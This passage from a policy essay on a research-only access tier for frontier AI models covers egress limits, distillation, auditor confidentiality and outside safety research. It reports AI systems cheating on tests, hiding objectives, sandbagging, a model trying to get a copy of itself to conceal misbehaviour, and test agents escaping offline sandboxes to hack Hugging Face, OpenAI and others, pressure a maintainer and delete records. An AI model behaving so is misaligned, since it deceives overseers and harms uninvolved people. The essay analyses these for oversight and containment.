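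The limit has to apply to the host as a whole. If 50 researchers each had their own allowance of 1 GB a day, a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts could copy out the weights in 21 days. If they shared a single 1 GB allowance, each researcher would have 20 MB a day, enough for about five million tokens of text at four bytes per token.

A company with many customers can't set such a low limit on outgoing data. If it sends out ten million replies a day, each 2,000 tokens long, that is 80 GB a day, and a thief who disguised the weights as replies could remove them in about two weeks. A research-only tier would have a few hundred users, so any large flow of data would stand out.

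The limit would force interpretability researchers to do more of their analysis on the host's computers. Suppose a model computes 7,000 numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer and stores each in two bytes. Recording a single layer while the model reads 60,000 tokens, or a few thousand short sentences, produces 840 MB, most of the daily allowance for the entire host. The team can instead train a probe on the host's computers and export only the probe, which takes up about 14 KB. Keeping the activations at the host also makes it harder for anyone to infer the weights from them.

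An egress limit restricts only data sent over the network. A portable drive that holds 1,050 GB fits in a pocket, so the host also needs locked rooms and rules against anyone connecting a drive while alone.

### Why it protects abilities much less

Distilling a model requires taking far less data than stealing its weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues describe this as abuse of OpenAI's API rather than a break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These counts come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't easily check them.

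Anthropic didn't say how much text that was, so the table estimates it by assuming 2,000 tokens per reply (about 1,500 words) and four bytes per token. The last column estimates the compute for training a trillion-weight model on the replies once, using the same rule of thumb as for fine-tuning.

| | Exchanges alleged | Text | Time to leave at 1 GB a day | Compute to train on it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
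| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 GB | Just over a day | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 27 GB | 27 days | 4 × 10^22 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 104 GB | 104 days | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| The weights themselves | | 1,050 GB | 1,050 days | |

Under the limit, the replies in the smallest alleged campaign would take little more than a day to leave, while the weights would take almost 900 times as long. Compression would widen the gap, since it shrinks text to a fraction of its size but hardly shrinks weights. Losing the replies would be less serious than losing the weights, because a distilled model copies only some of the original's abilities. But the RUSI taskforce's "medium" rating for theft through questions and answers looks too low for distillation, which needs only those questions and answers.

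Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this, because volume alone does little to distinguish a careful safety test from a distillation campaign. The 180-million-token ceiling suggested earlier for a sabotage study comes to 720 MB of text, or 60% of what DeepSeek allegedly took.

The host could instead let researchers read as much as they like but export very little. Someone reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 190,000 tokens a day, so reading DeepSeek's alleged 300 million tokens would take more than 1,500 days. Software on the host's computers could score the transcripts, and the team would export only the scores and a few excerpts. The panel could also compare the prompts with the approved question. A team that says it studies sabotage but asks for thousands of worked solutions in mathematics and coding should have to explain why.

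Limits on training would also provide some protection. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, retraining an existing trillion-weight model on as much text as MiniMax allegedly collected would exceed the ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Using the amount Moonshot allegedly collected would require permission, but using the amount DeepSeek allegedly collected would not. A company could also use a smaller model or split the work into several runs, so the treaty wouldn't reliably prevent training on stolen outputs.

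### Keeping both the model and the tests private

Evaluators need to keep their test questions from the developer, but a log of every session gives the host exactly those questions. Confidential computing could protect both sides. It uses chips with a sealed area, called a secure enclave, whose contents even the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read. An evaluation would work like this:

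1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the tests and reports a result. Both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed statement that identifies it.
3. Each side checks the statement, then sends its own material in encrypted form, the company its weights and the evaluator its questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tests, releases only the agreed result and erases the rest.

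Enclaves suit a fixed test that ends in a score, but they are poorly suited to exploratory research, because a researcher who wants to know why a model failed has to read its replies, which then leave the enclave. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves to prevent theft, but they list side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a computer's timing or power use, and they describe no evaluation that has used enclaves. The evaluators who worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 relied mostly on company devices and contracts.

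A simpler arrangement would be enough for most projects. The host could encrypt the full logs and give the key to the panel that approves projects. The panel would open the logs only if the volume or timing of a project's queries looked suspicious. The host would see how much each team used the model but not what the team asked. For the riskiest projects, such as those using a version without safeguards, the panel would need to read the logs routinely.

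### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In the best-known dispute about leaks to outside evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal design to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help investigate the Hugging Face attack.

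On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

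OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told AFP that they had acted outside established procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A spokeswoman said Signal wasn't an approved channel but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also alleged misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company didn't say in these statements what the information was.

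All three fired researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he shared a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself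 wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the senders can't use messages that have disappeared to clear themselves. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They are a reasonable protection against hackers, who can't steal a message that no longer exists, but a poor way to handle secrets that an employer may later ask about. OpenAI also handled the matter poorly if, as the researchers say, it never told them in writing what they had mishandled.

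The effect on other staff may last longer than the dispute. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations, and he asked companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to providing such rules, because an employee can tell in advance whether a topic is on the short list of exclusions. Anthropic says it excluded model architecture because of a high risk of leaks.

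A research-only tier should have a list like that for each project, and one approved messaging system that keeps a copy of everything. The host should have no right to search researchers' personal phones, and in return researchers should do no project work on them. Before ending anyone's access permanently, the host should put the accusation in writing and send the evidence to the panel. It could still suspend the account immediately, which would delay an innocent researcher's work but prevent further leaks.

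### Secrecy and warning the public

Rules against leaks can also keep people from hearing about a danger. The dismissed researchers had been warning inside OpenAI that new model designs could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control. The designs are trade secrets, so the warning is hard to explain without hinting at them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" but said he too worried about an industry race towards models that people can't monitor.

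Warnings about security itself raise the same difficulty. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its alignment team, for leaking. According to his account in Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he had earlier written a memo for some board members calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". The alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he says he checked for sensitive information before sharing. An OpenAI spokesperson disagreed with many of his claims about the company's work. The security reviews of December 2026 suggest he was right to worry about theft, but his memo doesn't show that he was right about the dismissal.

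Researchers can often describe a danger without revealing secrets. For example, an assessor could measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out any reasoning, and report that the new model does much better than the last one. This would warn readers that the model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it does, without telling competitors how the developer achieved the improvement. Similarly, researchers can report that a model can do something dangerous and leave out the instructions for doing it.

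If a developer announces that it has fixed a flaw and an assessor believes the fix is useless, the assessor may have to show the attack to convince anyone. If the developer has redaction rights, it could remove that evidence and leave the assessor looking unreasonable.

The RUSI taskforce suggests that contracts should require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, and should protect good-faith researchers. Quick reporting is sensible, but the developer may not want to act. In a research-only tier, the report should also go to the panel at the same time, and to a government institute if the danger is urgent. The panel could then give the host a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to fix the problem or argue for a longer delay. After that, the researcher could publish the conclusion, and the panel would decide separately whether to keep the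 method secret.

Researchers would also need protection if they went to the panel without telling the host first. They shouldn't lose their access for showing confidential material to the people the treaty appointed to see it, though a host could reasonably end someone's access for giving the same material to a journalist. But if the panel misses its deadline, researchers should be free to say publicly that they have reported a serious danger and that nobody has acted on it.

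## What outside research on restricted models has found

Panels, session logs and egress limits are justified only if research on restricted models makes AI safer. Outside researchers have studied enough closed and unreleased models to partly answer whether it does. They have found real problems, and companies have fixed some of them, but it is less clear how much of this work needed a restricted model.

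### The search for a planted objective

The best-known test of how much access matters is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They deliberately gave a language model a bad goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know what it was, to find it.

The goal involved reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models sometimes mistakenly give high scores to bad answers. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on documents describing such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had only read about, so it had apparently learned to aim for whatever reward models score highly. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this goal when asked.

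Three of the four teams that investigated had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective. The paper also introduced a technique in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to hide the objective may not apply.

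The result supports giving auditors deep access, but it comes from one model and one losing team. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment doesn't show which it needed more. The data may have made the task too easy, because it included documents about the flaws the model exploited. A goal that arose by accident would probably leave no such documents. People can't repeat the test once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The experiment also gave researchers a way to compare auditing tools.

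### Later tests of access levels

*AuditBench* used that approach on a larger scale, with 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the results.

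| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's turns, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's replies, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

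Black-box tools did best, which seems to contradict the 2025 experiment. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. Steering towards honesty hurt its performance most, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed the false leads.

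However, the auditor was a small AI model, and *AuditBench* found that it used good evidence badly. In one case, sparse autoencoders pointed to programming competitions, a strong clue that the audited model cheated on coding tests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions. Human experts might have done better, as they did in 2025. The best black-box tools also require the auditor to control the format of the text the model receives, which a chat window doesn't allow. A research-only tier should therefore offer that control by default, since it is easy to provide and reveals nothing about the weights.

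Another 2025 auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, tested for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *AuditBench* reports that black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain why results differ so much. In that study, researchers planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used the bias. The more often it did, the more often a black-box auditor succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). Black-box auditing therefore works well when models write down what they are doing, and would probably get worse if developers moved to models that reason less visibly.

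### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

The faults in the auditing games were planted, but in June 2026 METR (2026) found an unplanted one when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without its safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and answered a questionnaire about risk.

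METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted its cheating attempts.

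| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for something other than the skill being tested. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate gives very little information.

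METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It learned more about the model's conduct, because OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, no ordinary test before release can rule that out, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

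The evaluation didn't visibly affect the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published the same day, attributes the limited first release to a request from the US government. METR changed its tests later in the year, though nothing shows that this model was the reason. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes models as getting harder to measure.

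### The four-company pilot

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. It examined what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

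METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. People had started the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, so it wasn't quite the event METR had described, but it suggests that METR was right to take agents' abilities seriously.

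The study depended on unreleased models and on information about how companies monitor them, so outsiders with only public models could hardly have done it. Its terms make its conclusions weaker as a public check. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the pilot without METR saying so. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to keep on good terms with the companies. It named no change in any company's practices that resulted from the pilot.

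### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviews of a company's own safety case have had effects that are easy to trace, although mostly on documents. In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic then produced a second version, and METR expected the public report to follow it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The review found that the argument didn't adequately support its conclusion, although METR expected Anthropic to revise that report too.

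These reviews varied in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and about 15 interviews with staff over 11 weeks for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning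 threshold.

Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. If so, deep access changed the minds of people who already followed the subject closely. In September, by contrast, METR had only ten business days of API access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

Few outsiders can check the new conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and new steps on safety and security.

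### SecureBio's review

The most useful result of SecureBio's pilot review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons is that it showed such reviews are feasible. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside critique of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, cites SecureBio's report as an example to follow. An assessor with all the private data behind a company's decision and answers to follow-up questions could tell the public how risky the model is without running new experiments. SecureBio says it keeps control of its methods and interpretation and lets developers point out confidential business information for redaction.

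Anthropic disclosed no outside check of chemical and biological risks before it launched Mythos 5.1 in September. The critique agrees with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, but it calls the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have done the human testing, only three of them on chemical weapons, and in one automated test the model probably had fewer resources than the people it was compared with. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, can demand an external review of these reports. The Trust hadn't done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

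### Apollo and OpenAI's attempt to train out scheming

Apollo's joint project with OpenAI came closest to producing a remedy for scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* says the researchers measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They found this behaviour, which nobody had deliberately introduced, in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

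They then tried to remove it from the two OpenAI models with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read a written set of principles, such as a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and to reason about them before acting. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explains that the team started with the versions of o3 and o4-mini that customers already used. Those versions had been through ordinary alignment training, so the new training had to remove what the earlier training had left behind. The team spent most of the project looking for ways the result might fail.

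Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions fell about 30-fold, which would take a model that acts covertly in 13% of tests down to about 0.4%. The real improvement may be smaller, since some of the fall may come from models behaving well because they recognise a test. When the same researchers deleted o3's reasoning about being tested, its covert actions nearly doubled.

OpenAI reported updated results for GPT-5, and Futurism quoted the company admitting that its efforts to stop the model from deceiving and cheating were "not perfect". GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated at a record rate in METR's tests. The method hasn't solved the problem in practice, but this doesn't prove that it fails, because outsiders don't know how far OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6 Sol.

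The most concrete repair came from a study of the software around the models. After METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer, OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards. Reuters reports that one flaw could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, and that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. The record supports a modest version of the claim that studying restricted models lowers risk. Outsiders find problems that companies then correct or at least have to answer, but nobody has measured how much this reduces risk.

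### The case that smaller or public models are enough

A panel that asks whether a public model would be enough will often find that it would, at least for building tools. *AuditBench* used only models whose weights anyone can download, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, and released its trained versions so that others could repeat the tests. Researchers who plant a fault in a model also know what a tool should find, which they don't know with a frontier model. Without that knowledge, when a tool finds nothing, they can't tell whether the tool is bad or there is nothing to find.

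Work on public models can also carry over to closed ones, as it did when attacks developed on public models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Researchers who use NDIF work entirely with public models. Interpretability researchers in particular gain a lot from full access to a modest model, and usually much less from a few weeks of limited access to a stronger one.

A smaller model can still be above the cap, however. Meta says it trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Qwen 3 14B has a fifth as many weights, but its developer, Alibaba, trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *AuditBench* is therefore research on over-cap models. Because their weights are public, it could continue under most caps, though not under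 Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

The evidence therefore favours using published models, but there is much less evidence about whether models trained below 10^24 FLOP are good enough for research. Those models will improve as algorithms do, so that question should get easier to answer with time.

### The case that some failures need stronger models

Some faults seem to become common only as models get better. For example, a later experimental model reasoned openly about being tested far more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than its predecessors and tried to enlist another copy of itself in a cover-up, which requires understanding who is watching. A weak model may lack the skill to do this, so researchers would have no such behavior to study.

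A summary of an interview by the podcaster Robert Wiblin describes a limited period for studying scheming, when models are capable enough to scheme but not yet good enough to hide it completely. If that is right, the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 may be unusually well suited to this research.

Planted faults may also be poor imitations of natural ones. According to *AuditBench*, training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of it, which may be easier to detect than a fault that grew gradually during ordinary training. Its tools also didn't transfer reliably between versions of the same Llama model. Asking a model to continue raw text, with a helper's prompts, found over 80% of behaviours learned from documents, but helped little with those learned from example conversations once the models had been strongly trained not to confess. A method built on Llama may therefore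 not work on Mythos.

These studies are not conclusive because they compare models that differ in more than size. Newer models get more trial-and-error training on tasks, which may teach them to cheat whatever their size. If so, the same training could produce the same fault in a model below the cap. A direct test would run the same audit on a family of models that differ only in training compute, using faults that arose naturally. Companies could do this now with their existing smaller models, and a panel should want the results before it admits many teams to the tier.

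For now, it makes sense for researchers to develop a method on public models, then briefly check whether it still works on a restricted one, except when they are testing a particular model's dangerous capabilities.

### How long findings on a frozen set would last

Findings about today's models go out of date quickly. METR's original chart showed the length of task that frontier models could complete doubling about every four months. At that rate, frontier models a year later would complete tasks about eight times as long. METR's June findings were about a model that OpenAI has since followed with Astra.

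If the cap held, it would slow this. The frozen models would stay the most capable for some time, depending mainly on how fast algorithms improved. The table starts from the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite and shows how long a developer training exactly at the cap would need to match two over-cap models.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Model at 5 times the cap | Model at 100 times the cap |
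|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 2.9 years | 8.4 years |
| As estimated | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| Twice the estimate | 0.7 years | 2.1 years |

In the slowest row, limits on AI research worked. The fastest row is plausible if research continued freely, because a cap might not remove the causes of Anthropic's recent speed-up. METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. But experiments need compute too, so a cap would probably slow some of this progress.

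Once models below the cap matched the old model, there would be little reason to keep it in the tier, and measurements of its abilities would be mostly of historical interest. Knowledge of how scheming or cheating develops could stay useful for longer if new models were built in a similar way. But if developers switched to designs that show less of their reasoning, a method for reading the old models' chains of thought might fail on new models, even ones that were no more capable.

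With a small frozen set, researchers could also spend years refining methods that work only on those few models. *AuditBench* guarded against this by developing its tools on 12 of its 56 models and then testing them on the whole set. A panel could similarly keep one or two over-cap models out of everyday research and let teams use them only for a final check.

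## How research use could add risk

Research on an over-cap model could also do harm. A test can spill over into unrelated computers, and a method meant to make models safer can make them more powerful. Researchers might also use the model to write their code and run their experiments, which would keep it in use under the name of research. Spillovers are the best documented of these risks, because several accidents came to light within a few weeks in summer 2026.

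### Tests that reached real systems

That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all found that models had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had turned off safeguards to see what the models could do.

The largest case occurred during a hacking test of several OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never planned to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they began leaving messages for one another and got onto the internet. On 9 July one of them took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. By 12 July the agents had high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research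 cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led the company to start shutting the tests down. OpenAI says that the agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and that its own customers' data was unaffected.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the test also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

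OpenAI could have caught it sooner. It hadn't monitored chains of thought in these tests, and it says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed. One internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the staff who handled a related breakdown in early July didn't realise what was going on. METR and Redwood's analysis doesn't cover that failure, because OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. Those dates also leave out most of the attack on OpenAI's own network.

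OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. An outside partner had built all four tests and connected them to the internet by mistake, while the prompts told the models they were offline. The cases involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. In one, a model attacked a real company with a name like that of the fictional target and deleted some of its records. In the case that worried Anthropic most, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that Mythos 5 had published.

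In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that an April incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January case strengthens this criticism, since Anthropic took about seven months to find it.

The British case happened between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine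 on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. They have found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, but it hadn't told them to keep away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. That prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

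OpenAI (2026) reported a smaller case at Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models. Another environment that should have been offline was mistakenly connected to the internet, and a model attacked a real website that had the same address as the fictional target.

| Test | When | Scale | Internet access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | July 2026 | Modal, Hugging Face and an OpenAI research cluster | Agents got round the block | Security alert on 19 July |
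| Anthropic, at an outside partner | January 2026 onwards | Seven runs, four incidents | On by mistake | Search of stored transcripts from 23 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July 2026 | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | On deliberately | Security alert on 28 July |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | Reported 29 July 2026 | One website | On by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI |

### The tier would keep the riskiest use

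These models were more dangerous in safety tests than they would have been in customers' hands. OpenAI recreated its hacking test and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the software and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Anthropic says that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. A research-only tier would end ordinary use, which is safer in this respect, and keep the tests without safeguards, while sealing the weights would stop both.

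The British figures also suggest that a host should expect this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, about one in five of the 43 it took part in. The institute warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. The rate under other conditions could be far lower, but a project that needs 3,000 runs, like the sabotage study described earlier, would have to plan for this behaviour even at a rate of one in 1,000.

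Keeping the computers offline is the obvious response to this risk. After the British incident, some observers thought the models clearly should never have had open internet access, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Others thought the word "rogue" was misleading for a model that hacked after being told to. Schneier's site credits the institute with publishing some of its prompts, which neither company did.

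A model tested offline may look weaker than it is because it can't fetch its own tools. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know its full strength, so testing it with internet access may be worth some risk. The research-only tier would already be withholding its models from the public, so a slightly low test result would matter very little. Its hosts could therefore leave the internet off in nearly every case.

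Simulations are also weaker evidence about a model's character. Anthropic built a replica of the Mythos 5 case and tested newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the researchers can't tell how these models would act on a real network. Safe experiments may not be able to answer some questions about these models.

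Some safety research also deliberately creates a model that behaves worse. In August Anthropic described training a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own rewards, and gave advice on making biological weapons because it was trying to satisfy a program that was grading it. The experiment supported the company's suspicion that flawed training tasks cause such behaviour. Nothing escaped, because another model simulated every outside system, but the experiment still produced weights that nobody should run carelessly. A host should keep such copies apart from the original and delete them when the project ends.

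### Changes since the summer

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, while it added protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the conditions outside testers must now accept. Tests run in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each evaluation. Testers first try to break the isolation under close supervision and confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts contain instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements about the environment, which may turn out to be false. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model acts outside its permitted limits.

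OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above can use tools in tests or trial-and-error training. After a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also changing its training to reward models for recognising impossible tasks and stopping. The British institute now requires testers to justify internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that its tasks can be solved.

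These are sensible rules, and a treaty could make them a condition of hosting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' pauses were a good first step but that slowdowns needed to be predictable and verifiable. Containment needs to be predictable and verifiable too, since all of these changes are voluntary and outsiders can't easily check them.

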